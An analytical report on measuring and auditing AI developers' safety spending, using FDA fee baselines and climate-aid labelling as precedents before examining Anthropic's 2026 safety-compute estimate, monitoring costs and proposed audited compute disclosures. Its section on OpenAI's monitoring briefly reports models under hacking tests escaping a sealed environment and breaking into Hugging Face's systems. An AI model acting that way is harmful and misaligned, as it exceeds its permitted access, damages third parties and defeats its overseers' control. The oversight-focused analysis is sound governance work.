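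The statute sets this last condition by making fees available "to defray increases in the costs" of drug review above the 1997 level. That level includes only costs paid from ordinary funding, not from fees. To calculate the minimum for 2025, the FDA multiplied the $147.96 million of ordinary funding it had spent on drug review in 1997 by 1.943594, the ratio of the consumer price index in October 2023 to the index in October 1996. The result was $287.6 million. The agency had spent $399.0 million, so it met the condition.

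An auditor can check every part of this calculation, because the baseline is a past amount and the government publishes the price index. The FDA also knows the minimum before the year begins. But the test has become fairly loose. The agency could have cut ordinary spending on drug review by $111 million, or 28 percent, and still passed. The condition on its total funding is looser still. The minimum was $1.59 billion and actual funding was $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut that funding by more than half without stopping the fees.

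Congress has also moved the test's baseline year from 1992 to 1997, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Under the current version, the FDA can count certain other specified costs towards the minimum, which makes the test easier to pass because the baseline includes only drug-review costs.

In talks with industry about the next fee law, the FDA proposed writing the 2025 minimums into the statute and updating the inflation adjustment to match. That would simplify the calculation but apparently keep the $287.6 million minimum instead of raising it to what the agency spends. The FDA also argued that more flexibility might help while its budget was uncertain.

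### Correct tags and missing additionality

Suppose an agency spends 100 units of ordinary funding on safety reviews. Companies then start paying fees of 50, and the government cuts the ordinary funding to 60.

| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funding | 100 | 60 |
| Fees | 0 | 50 |
| Total for safety reviews | 100 | 110 |

The agency spends all 50 in fees on safety reviews, and every timesheet and invoice has the correct tag. Yet total spending rises by only 10, because the other 40 replaces government money, which the government can now spend on anything. An auditor who examined only the fee account would find nothing wrong.

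A baseline of 100 would catch this, because ordinary funding of 60 falls below it. A lower baseline would catch only part of it. If the baseline were 72 percent of current funding, as the FDA's was in 2025, the government could cut its contribution from 100 to 72 and keep the fees. Total spending would then be 122, with 28 of the 50 in fees replacing ordinary funding.

If the agency failed the test because ordinary funding had fallen to 60, it would lose its fees, and spending on reviews would drop from 110 to 60. The threat of losing the fees gives the government a strong reason to maintain its funding, but carrying out the threat would harm the reviews the law is meant to protect.

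The baseline also can't show what would have happened without the fees. If a recession had forced the government to cut its funding to 60 anyway, the fees would have added the full 50.

### A baseline for a fast-growing developer

A 1997 baseline adjusted for consumer prices works tolerably well for a government agency, but an AI developer's budget can multiply within a year. Suppose a developer spends $80 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety. The next year, its research budget grows to $3 billion, including a $50 million grant reserved for safety. The funder wants the grant to add to the developer's own safety spending, so it must choose a baseline for that spending.

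| Baseline for the developer's own spending | Minimum ($m) | Total with grant ($m) | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending plus 3% inflation | 82.4 | 132.4 | 4.4% |
| A $150m plan approved before the grant | 150 | 200 | 6.7% |
| Last year's 8% share | 240 | 290 | 9.7% |

Under a baseline like the FDA's, the developer would pass even though safety's share of its research fell from 8 to 4.4 percent. The baseline would protect against an outright cut, but not against safety work falling behind as the company grew.

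The approved plan comes closest to what the developer would have spent without the grant. An auditor could check its date and who approved it. However, the developer writes the plan itself, so managers who expected a grant could deliberately set the safety budget low. The funder would therefore want a plan approved before any discussion of the grant.

If the developer kept last year's share, safety spending would grow with the company but fall whenever the research budget shrank. The funder could guard against this by also requiring the developer to spend at least as much as the year before. The funder would also have to fix the definition of the research budget, as with other targets based on one.

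Growth within the year creates a further problem. Suppose the developer's quarterly research spending is $300 million, $550 million, $850 million and $1,300 million. An 8 percent floor would require $24 million of safety spending in the first quarter and $104 million in the last. If the funder checked only the annual total of $240 million, the developer could postpone nearly all of it until December. Quarterly checks would prevent that, perhaps with some allowance for projects that start late.

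Consumer prices are also a poor guide to the cost of AI research. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent, a developer could meet a floor set in chip-hours with 30 percent less money, while the money required by a floor set in dollars would buy about 43 percent more computation. Researchers' salaries might rise over the same period. Separate floors for staff hours and chip-hours would avoid having to combine salaries and computation prices in one index.

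A developer that pays for safety work entirely from its own revenue has no grant to lose, but an auditor could still check its claims against a spending baseline. OpenAI, for example, presented its Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing safety work. An auditor could have checked that claim if OpenAI had recorded its spending on the existing work in July 2023 and kept the same definitions afterwards.

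## Climate labels on foreign aid

Outsiders have checked spending labels most thoroughly in foreign aid, where the projects and their labels are in a public database. In 2009, rich countries promised to provide or raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries limit climate change and adapt to it. They never agreed on what counts as climate finance, and most calculate their totals from labels their own officials put on aid projects. The reported total reached $136.7 billion in 2024, according to Down To Earth. A government gets credit for every project it labels, much as an AI developer would for every job it tagged as safety work.

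### How the Rio markers work

The labels are known as Rio markers, after the environmental conventions of the 1992 Rio summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the database, and its handbook *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) defines three scores. A project scores 2 if climate is a "principal" objective, meaning the donor would not have funded the project without that objective. It scores 1 if climate is a "significant" objective, meaning the project has other main aims but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate as well. It scores 0 if officials examined it and found no significant climate aim. If nobody examined it, the field stays blank.

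Officials score a project's stated purpose, not its results. For example, a donor's project to help clinics treat water-borne diseases can count as climate adaptation if its documents say that climate change is making those diseases more common and that the clinics need to cope with the increase. The same work can't count if the documents never mention climate change.

The OECD calls the markers "descriptive rather than quantitative". A score of 1 applies to the whole project, whether climate measures take up 5 percent or 45 percent of its budget. Carbon Brief's *COP29* explains that governments use the markers to calculate climate finance because the UN has given them no official guidance.

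Most governments calculate their climate finance by multiplying each project's cost by a fixed percentage that depends on its score. They nearly always count 100 percent of a project scored 2, but the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) shows wide differences for projects scored 1. A $100 million road scored 1 counts as $30 million of climate finance if Canada pays for it, $40 million if Norway does, $50 million if Germany does and $100 million if Poland does.

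Some governments estimate a percentage for each project instead, and they tend to get lower figures. France's development agency most often estimates 22 or 23 percent for projects scored 1. Finland's most common figures are 20 percent for adaptation and 10 percent for cutting emissions. These countries may fund different kinds of projects from other donors, but the comparison suggests that the usual 40 or 50 percent is generous.

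### Re-reading the project descriptions

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment*, searched 636,962 aid projects from 1995 to 2008 for climate keywords and checked some of the results by hand. Donors had put a climate marker on 10,414 of the projects. Belgium had marked a "Love movie festival" and a project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and New Zealand had marked tobacco control.

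The error rate ranges from 31 to 73 percent, depending on what counts as an error. Of the marked projects, 31 percent clearly had nothing to do with climate. Another 28 percent had descriptions too short to judge, and counting those as errors raises the rate to 59 percent. The marker at that time covered only cutting emissions, not adaptation. Just 27 percent of the marked projects clearly met that narrower definition, and counting all the others as errors gives 73 percent.

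Michaelowa and Michaelowa also found 3,254 unmarked projects that would have helped to cut emissions, more than the 2,798 marked projects they could confirm. Carelessness probably explains many of the errors in both directions. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa also tested whether political conditions in the donor country predicted its labelling, and concluded that these had a systematic influence.

The OECD introduced a separate marker for adaptation in 2009, and donors first applied it to their 2010 aid. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that donors gave this marker for 2012.

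| Category | Donors' count | Count after re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is the principal aim | 1,393 | 874 |
| Adaptation is a significant aim | 3,807 | 443 |
| Not explicitly adaptation | – | 3,444 |
| Too little information | – | 439 |

The number of "principal" projects fell by 37 percent, while the number of "significant" ones fell by 88 percent. Adaptation aid fell from $10.1 billion to $2.35 billion. One of the rejected projects was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

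Reading thousands of descriptions is slow, so Toetzke and colleagues trained a language model to do it. Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022) describes how they applied it to 2.7 million descriptions from 2000 to 2019. Their estimate of climate finance for 2016 to 2019 was about 64 percent below the official figures. *Under the Green Canopy*, a later study using the same model, estimates that on current trends donors might not reach the $100 billion goal until 2032. In June 2026 Oxfam published *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), which gives a method for estimating the real value of climate finance in 2023 and 2024.

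### The donors' defence

In 2010 the OECD replied to Michaelowa and Michaelowa that keywords miss many kinds of climate work, that the public descriptions are sometimes extremely short, and that officials may have seen much more information than the researchers did. It also objected to counting a $100 million project the same as one worth a few thousand dollars. Weikmans and colleagues addressed some of these objections by reading every description and adding up the money, but they still relied on the same short descriptions.

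They had two answers to that problem: some officials who apply the markers know no more about a project than its public description, and the rules require a project's documents to state the adaptation aim explicitly, so a description that never mentions it is a bad sign. The OECD's own 2013 review partly supports them, finding that the descriptions of "principal" projects generally showed a focus on adaptation but those of "significant" projects seldom made the aim explicit. A review of Sweden's aid found that only half of its adaptation labels were correct.

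Still, a project's documents can run to hundreds of pages, and the database contains only a summary. Someone has to read the full files to find out how much this matters.

The aid charity CARE estimated how much of the budgets of 112 projects in six countries really went to climate adaptation (Hattle, Roy and colleagues, 2021, *Climate Adaptation Finance*). Local researchers based the estimates on project documents and their own knowledge of the work on the ground. Donors had reported $6.2 billion for adaptation. The researchers judged $2.6 billion of it, or 42 percent, to be over-reported and found $0.2 billion that donors had failed to report.

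The 42 percent figure may not hold for aid in general, because CARE wants rich countries to pay more for adaptation and its researchers deliberately included the ten largest projects in each country. Japan and the World Bank accounted for 84 percent of the over-reporting. The rate for all the other donors combined was about 25 percent, and seven of them, including Germany and the European Union, under-reported more than they over-reported.

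Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, measured the effect of the short descriptions. They trained a language model on Weikmans and colleagues' judgements and ran it on 117 projects that CARE's experts had reviewed using detailed files. Using the descriptions alone, the model classified 54 percent of these projects as scored too high by donors, while the experts judged that only 22 percent were.

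Borst and colleagues used the difference to correct a much larger estimate. The model flagged 75 percent of 46,280 climate-marked projects from five large donors. Their correction is

share experts would flag = share the model flags × (A ÷ B)

where A is the proportion of the model's flags that the experts confirm, and B is the proportion of the experts' flags that the model catches. From the 117 projects, they put A ÷ B at about 0.43, which reduces the 75 percent to 32 percent. Because the sample is small, the plausible range runs from 20 to 48 percent. The correction also assumes that the ratio is the same for the whole database as for CARE's projects.

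This is probably the best single estimate of how much donors inflate the labels. It is less than half the estimate from the descriptions alone, but it still means about one in three marked projects has too high a score.

Differences in description length can also distort comparisons between donors. Japan's descriptions had a median length of 78 characters, compared with 315 for the other four donors, and the model's labels matched the donors' labels more often when the descriptions were longer. Some of Japan's apparent over-reporting may therefore be due to its shorter descriptions.

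### Wrong labels and partly relevant projects

Some labels are wrong. Japan reported $432 million for two projects in Vietnam, a bridge in Hanoi and an expressway, as adaptation finance. In 2019 its aid agency confirmed to CARE that neither project targeted adaptation, but it did not commit to correcting the figures.

In other cases the label may be right but the amount too high. Japan used to count the full cost of every project scored 1. Hattle and colleagues calculated that counting 40 percent instead would have cut Japan's reported adaptation finance for the six countries by $1.5 billion over five years. Japan has since lowered the share it counts to 50 percent, which by itself halves the amount it reports for such projects.

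The hardest cases are projects that partly serve the labelled purpose. The World Bank committed $600 million to a programme in Ethiopia that gives food and cash to people facing hunger, often because of drought, and reported $313 million of it as adaptation. Hattle and colleagues accepted $206 million, although they found that only about $17 million had a stated long-term focus. A reader could defend a figure near $17 million by treating food aid as short-term relief, or the World Bank's figure by treating survival of a drought as the most basic form of adaptation. This disagreement is about what adaptation means, so more documents would not settle it.

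Japan's aid agency argued that a $470 million loan to the Philippines after a typhoon had indirectly "freed up" national funds to respond to the disaster. But nobody tracked how the government spent the freed money, and some of the loan went to repaying earlier loans, many of them from Japan. An AI developer could similarly argue that a product team's revenue supports safety research. An auditor should accept such a claim only if the developer can show where the money went.

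Development banks are supposed to count only the extra cost of adaptation, much like charging safety only the incremental cost of a joint training run, but their estimates can still be generous. For a $500 million project to rebuild homes after an earthquake in Nepal, the World Bank reported 86 percent as adaptation. Hattle and colleagues pointed out that this implied spending about $3,000 on climate-proofing each home and $500 on rebuilding it. Oxfam's *Unaccountable Adaptation* examined 15 Asian Development Bank projects and found potential over-reporting of 44 percent on average.

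The calculation for Nepal is a useful check because it works without agreement on what counts as adaptation. An auditor could apply the same check to a joint training run. If a developer charges 86 percent of the run's cost to safety, the remaining 14 percent has to be a believable price for the new capabilities.

### Applying this to safety tags

If an AI developer let its teams choose between "safety", "partly safety" and "not safety", they would probably use the middle tag more and more over time. The share of bilateral aid with a climate marker has risen from 7 to 27 percent since 2009, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, and most of the marked aid has a 1, the middle score. Some of this growth must be real, since governments care more about climate than they did. But a 1 is easy to justify and hard to disprove, and a "partly safety" tag would be too.

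The developer would then have to choose what percentage of joint work to count as safety spending. In the invented ledger, direct safety work costs $80 million and joint work $170 million. Total safety spending is $114 million if the developer counts 20 percent of the joint work, $148 million at 40 percent and $250 million at 100 percent. The developer should at least have to publish the percentage, as most donors in the OECD's survey now do.

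A separate code for unassessed work would also help. The United States never used the 0 in the years Michaelowa and Michaelowa studied, so they could not tell whether officials had rejected a project or never assessed it. An auditor has the same problem if a developer leaves most of its jobs untagged.

The OECD now uses automated checks, including AI models, to find projects whose title and description show no clear link to the environmental aim, and it sends them back to the donor for revision. These checks should catch cases like the Hanoi bridge, but they also give officials a reason to add a sentence about climate to the description without changing the project. Engineers could do the same with safety, using a language model to write the sentence. An auditor should therefore rely on descriptions that teams wrote before they received the compute.

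The biggest difference is that donors publish a description of nearly every project, while AI developers keep much of their research confidential, often for good reasons. A project title can reveal a new training method to competitors, and the details of a safety test can help someone evade it. CARE's researchers also had trouble getting documents, even though aid is supposed to be transparent. Japan withheld files on four projects in Vietnam, and Germany's aid agency refused to share detailed documents on three projects in Ghana and Ethiopia. But the researchers lived in the countries concerned and could see what a donor had built, whereas a training run leaves nothing for an outsider to visit.

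If a developer published a random sample of its project descriptions, outsiders would probably overestimate the mislabelling, as they did with aid. An auditor with access to the full files could correct for this. Suppose outsiders reject 100 of 200 published safety projects, and the auditor reads the files of 40 projects drawn at random from the 200. Outsiders had rejected 20 of these 40, but the auditor finds that only 10 have the wrong tag. The outsiders' rate is about twice the auditor's, so the best estimate of mislabelling in the whole sample is 25 percent instead of 50. The developer would have to show confidential files to only one auditor, and only for 40 projects.

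## Anthropic's 2026 estimate of its safety compute

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research compute went to safety. In the same post, it measured how much AI research its own AI does and how well people oversee its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic presented the measurements as a way for the public to follow the pace of AI development.

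Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. It also excludes the compute for safety classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for misuse.

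Leaving out dual-use work can greatly lower the figure. In the invented ledger, it cuts safety's share of compute from 25 to 5 percent. Neither press account gives the amount of Anthropic's dual-use compute, so readers have a lower bound on its safety compute but no upper bound.

The classifiers probably run mainly on customers' conversations, which research compute does not include, so adding them back to safety also means adding them to the total. If a developer uses 1,000 units of compute for research, including 60 for safety, and another 40 for classifiers, counting the classifiers raises safety's share from 6 to 9.6 percent (100 of 1,040).

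Neither account explains how Anthropic sorted individual jobs, and an auditor would need to see the rule in writing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose such a rule for laws or pledges that would limit the compute used to make AI more capable. They accept that no rule can draw the boundary exactly and would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's treatment of dual-use work errs in the same direction.

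But a rule that works well for limiting capability research can still measure safety work poorly. Westover and Sheffield treat jobs that use little compute as negligible, although many small jobs could together make up much of a developer's safety work. They also suggest that the rule could drop its exemption for narrow safety research if it proves too hard to apply. Those projects would then count as capability research, and a safety share based on the rule would fall towards zero.

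### Two readings of 12 percent

Press accounts of the post also give a figure of 12 percent, but they differ on what it measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would be twice its share of research compute overall.

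If the company used 1,000 units of compute for research, EconoTimes' version means that AI-driven research used 120 of them, but leaves open how much of that was safety work. Under IT之家's version, AI-driven research used at most 500 units, because 12 percent of 500 is 60, the total that went to safety.

EconoTimes' reading seems to fit the purpose of the post better. It reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents, and a developer would need to know these two shares to run such policies. But that evidence is circumstantial, and IT之家 wrote within a day of the post and gave more detail on the compute estimate, so the 12 percent is not safe to cite as a safety share. Both accounts agree on the 6 percent.

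### Checking a single week

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is right about whether recorded compute use took place, because an auditor can match job logs against usage records.

Completeness is harder to test because Anthropic divides a single pool of compute among research, customers and internal use. A developer could raise its reported safety share by classifying capability research as internal use.

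To test classification, the auditor would look for jobs counted as safety that also made models more capable. Anthropic's rule excludes such jobs, so each one found would lower the 6 percent figure. Allocation raises fewer problems than usual, because a company that excludes joint work doesn't have to divide it. The company still needs a conversion rate between types of chip and a rule for idle chips.

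A single week's share can differ widely from the yearly average. Suppose safety teams use 3 percent of research compute in 40 ordinary weeks and 15 percent in the 12 weeks when the company is testing new models for release. Their average over the year is about 5.8 percent, a figure that no single week would show. The share can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If a training run that uses 400 of the 1,000 units finishes and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share of the remaining research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent.

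An auditor would therefore want data for a full quarter, or for several weeks that someone outside the company picked at random afterwards. Little suggests that Anthropic chose a flattering week, since 6 percent looks low beside the 20 and 25 percent in other pledges and proposals. Safety's share of all compute would be lower still, at 3.3 percent, if customers took 45 percent of Anthropic's compute, as in Gan's reference case, and research took the rest.

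Anthropic warns that safety research often needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's overall safety effort. This is plausible, and the invented ledger assumes the same. A figure for safety staffing in the same week in July would show how far the explanation holds for Anthropic.

One week of data gives no evidence on additionality, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. If Anthropic continues to publish such data, as it hopes to, and keeps the same definitions, the July estimate could serve as a baseline.

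### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and accepts that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include monitoring figures such as the compute share.

No outsider seems to have published a check of the 6 percent figure. By November 2026 at least one outside organisation, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, had seen a good deal of Anthropic's internal evidence, and it describes its access as high. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not how much compute went to safety.

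*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. One of them, as listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Under such a law, evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill to see its job logs.

METR's assessment also suggests what an evaluator could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

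A redacted compute audit can still have value, since company auditors also publish an opinion and keep their working papers private. However, readers of a company audit can look up the accounting standards behind the opinion. An evaluator who confirmed the 6 percent figure would need to publish at least the definition of safety work and an estimate of the error.

### When AI agents do the research

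Staff time is becoming a less accurate measure of research effort as AI does more of the work. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either collaborated with people on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

According to IT之家, Anthropic reached these figures by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July work records, messages and documents, and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role. An auditor would want people to rate a sample too, since Anthropic's models were assessing their own contribution. The hierarchy closely resembles a work breakdown structure. If Anthropic gave a charge code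 to each of the 378 most detailed categories, it could tag compute by task.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time but still use compute. One of its examples is a safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers took the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and measured how much of it a method closed. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined agent time, using about $18,000 of compute, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

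At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, two researchers working 40 hours each cost $12,000. People still chose the agents' problem and wrote the scoring rules, which might take 10 hours and cost $1,500. A ledger of staff hours would show safety work falling from 80 hours to 10, while one that included all costs would show $19,500 for the agents' project, compared with $12,000 for the two researchers plus the cost of any compute they used.

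Compute may also grow because, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. A company that minimised its costs under this formula would spend 55 percent of its research budget on labour and 45 percent on experiments. If agents supplied half the labour by cost, its accounts would show 27.5 percent for staff and 72.5 percent for compute, because the agents' share would be counted as compute.

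This shift can distort comparisons between years. Suppose the developer in the invented ledger halves its staff spending in every category and moves the savings to compute for agents within each category. Safety's share of compute rises from 5 percent (30 of 600) to 7.6 percent (55 of 725), although the company spends exactly as much on safety as before. The share rises because safety work relied more heavily on staff than the company's other work did.

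The compute that agents use must therefore carry a tag, as an engineer's hours do on a timesheet. Tagging it is complicated because agents delegate tasks to other agents, sometimes dozens at a time. Larsen and Dean propose that developers log which agent started each research job, and which jobs and agents it started in turn. Every job could then inherit the tag on the engineer's original request.

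Inherited tags are convenient but can be wrong for much of the work. Suppose the research engineer starts an agent under SAFE-2.1 to build a deception test. The agent uses 640 chip-hours on the test and another 2,000 to speed up software that the training team also uses. The safety cost centre is then charged for all 2,640 chip-hours, although 76 percent of them went to joint work.

The agent could instead choose a tag for each job, but then no employee would certify the choice. However, agents can leave a much fuller record than people do. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which reviews completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and humans review only the 50 or so most serious. People couldn't check every tag at that scale. Similar software could compare each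 tag with what the agent did, and an auditor could read a random sample to estimate how often the software was wrong.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

Monitoring also uses compute, and developers must decide whether to count it as safety spending. The monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the added cost. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. In early August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework.

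The monitoring can reasonably be counted as safety spending, because it exists to prevent harm and produces nothing that OpenAI can sell. But it is also a cost of doing risky research. OpenAI slowed its training to meet its own standards for alignment, security and monitoring, so the riskiest work presumably could not go ahead without monitoring.

A developer's safety spending should not include the cost of cleaning up after a break-in by its own models, just as Harpster excluded PG&E's spending on the San Bruno explosion. Monitoring future work is closer to installing new safety equipment, so it would be harsh to exclude it merely because the break-in prompted it.

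The choice can change a reported share considerably. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of research compute, 60 of them for safety research, and adds monitoring at OpenAI's rate of 20 percent.

| Work under monitoring | Monitoring compute | Safety share if monitoring is safety | Safety share if monitoring is a production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 300 units | 60 | 11.3% | 5.7% |
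| All 940 units outside safety research | 188 | 20.9% | 5.1% |

Counting monitoring as safety can reward a developer for taking more risks. In the middle row, another 100 units of risky training would bring 20 units of monitoring and raise the safety share from 11.3 to 11.9 percent. Counting monitoring as a production cost is also flawed, because the safety share then falls whenever the developer monitors more of its work.

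A separate line for monitoring avoids both problems. Larsen and Dean would log monitoring as its own type of job, linked to the work it covers. The developer in the middle row could then report 60 units of safety research, 60 of monitoring and 300 of monitored work. Readers would see how much of its work the developer considers risky and how much compute it uses to monitor that work. Since Anthropic left its classifiers out of the 6 percent, a comparable figure from OpenAI would leave out at least the monitoring of customers' use.

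OpenAI also stopped reinforcement-learning training, which teaches models by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. A pause like this may lose a company a lot of time without adding anything to its safety cost centre, but it can still raise safety's share of the compute in use. If the paused training normally used 200 of the developer's 1,000 units and those chips stood idle, that share would rise from 6 to 7.5 percent. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and meanwhile ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. The evaluations would belong under a safety tag, but the training jobs would need checking one by one.

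## The 2026 proposals for audited reports of compute use

Anthropic's estimate covered a single week. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that had proposed minimum compute shares that summer, published a plan for audited reports that would cover the whole year. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that the leading developers should regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors should verify the reports. A week later Larsen and Dean set out a procedure for doing this.

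The plan is meant to slow capability research, not to prove how much a company spends on safety. Lifland calls this "pacing", which means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. A company that promised to limit its capability research would have to convince competitors it had done so, and they would have little reason to trust an unaudited figure. Lifland therefore treats the audit as essential and publication as desirable but less necessary.

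These proposals are provisional. Lifland reports medium confidence in the arguments. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

### From job logs to a published report

The developer first records every use of its chips in one database. The entry for a research job includes its owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time, the code and the datasets. When a model answers customers or employees, the entry also includes the model and the amount of text it processed. The developer keeps the conversation too, unless it has agreed not to store that user's data.

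Larsen and Dean illustrate the log with invented entries. In one, an employee uses 96,000 chip-hours to run a training program on what appears to be a collection of web text. In another, an employee uses 12,400 chip-hours on an evaluation program and a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. An auditor would have to open the code to find out whether the second job was a test for dangerous behaviour or part of ordinary capability research.

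The proposed log has no field for a job's purpose, which is the main difference from a cost centre. With a cost centre, the engineer tags the job SAFE-2.1 when she submits it. Under this plan, the company classifies the job afterwards, using both AI software and human reviewers. This stops the engineer from picking a flattering tag, but the reviewers have to infer what she was trying to do. A company could easily use both methods, and an auditor could usefully start with the jobs where the tag and the later classification disagree.

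Next, the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 hours of a newer chip for capability research and 50,000 hours of H100s for safety. Safety's share is 20 percent (50,000 of 250,000) if the developer counts each new chip as two H100s, but 14.3 percent (50,000 of 350,000) if it counts each as three. Larsen and Dean would require the company to publish its conversion ratios.

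The company then sorts the work into capability research and everything else, and estimates how much compute was idle. Idle compute includes spare chips on standby, downtime and newly installed racks not yet in use. Larsen and Dean give example results for a company that is limiting its capability research and for one that is not.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
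| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean describe the 2 percent as part of the 19 percent, but the column adds up to 100 only if the two are separate. They also count the 2 percent as capability, which brings the capability total to 66 percent. With pacing, the capability total is 20 percent, so the second row must be about 1 percent.

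The closest figure to a safety share in the first column is probably the 4 percent for non-capability research. It could be higher or lower than the true share, because the category can include product development that does not make models more capable and excludes safety research that does make them more capable. The 4 percent is 5.9 percent of research compute (4 of 68), close to Anthropic's 6 percent.

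The second column shows that the plan depends little on safety spending. Pacing frees 46 percentage points of compute, of which 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to non-capability research. A developer could give all 46 to customers and still meet a limit on capability research.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a report every two weeks, which would remove doubt about whether a company had picked a favourable week. Each report would give the totals, the method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of a random sample of non-capability projects. They say the company should publish through a channel where false figures carry penalties, though they accept that executives could still lie or that employees could hide work from them. They expect the reports to help even before an auditor is involved, because a chief executive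 who has to stand behind the figures will probably want staff to check them first.

### Checking the visible compute and looking for the rest

Lifland divides the audit into two tasks: checking that the company used the compute in its records as it claims, and checking that it used no other compute. Of the five questions an auditor asks about safety spending, the first task covers occurrence and classification, and the second covers completeness.

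Three kinds of accounting error matter most. A company can misclassify capability research. It can obtain research from outside suppliers, for instance by using another developer's model, so that the work runs on chips missing from its own log. Or it can own or rent capacity that it never recorded. Better classification fixes only the first error. To detect the other two, the auditor has to start from evidence outside the log, as in any test of completeness.

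Unrecorded compute is a much bigger problem for a limit on capability research than for a safety share. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 units of compute, with 200 for capability research and 110 for safety, but leaves out 100 units of capability research. Safety's true share is 10 percent instead of 11, but the developer has used 300 units for capability research, 50 percent more than it reported.

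Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would put companies under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even then, but this estimate is untested because no developer has tried the system under such a limit.

An error of 6 percent would be tolerable for pacing but could make a safety figure useless. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 20 percent for capability might really be using 26 percent, still far below the 66 percent it would use without pacing. But 6 percent of all compute is more than the 4 percent for non-capability research in the first column. Even if the error is only 6 percent of the capability line, it comes to 3.8 percent of all compute, so nearly all of the supposed non-capability research could be capability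 research.

### Which compute belongs in the total

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) had already addressed part of the completeness problem. Their paper, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposes seven principles for measuring the cost and compute of developing a model. They had in mind laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, so they worried that developers would report too little.

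The proposals' first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses, including what it uses on versions it abandons. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on the final training run, 60 on abandoned versions, 20 on preparing data and 20 on testing for weapons risks. Safety's share is 16.7 percent (20 of 120) if the developer counts only the final run and the tests, but 10 percent (20 of 200) if it counts everything.

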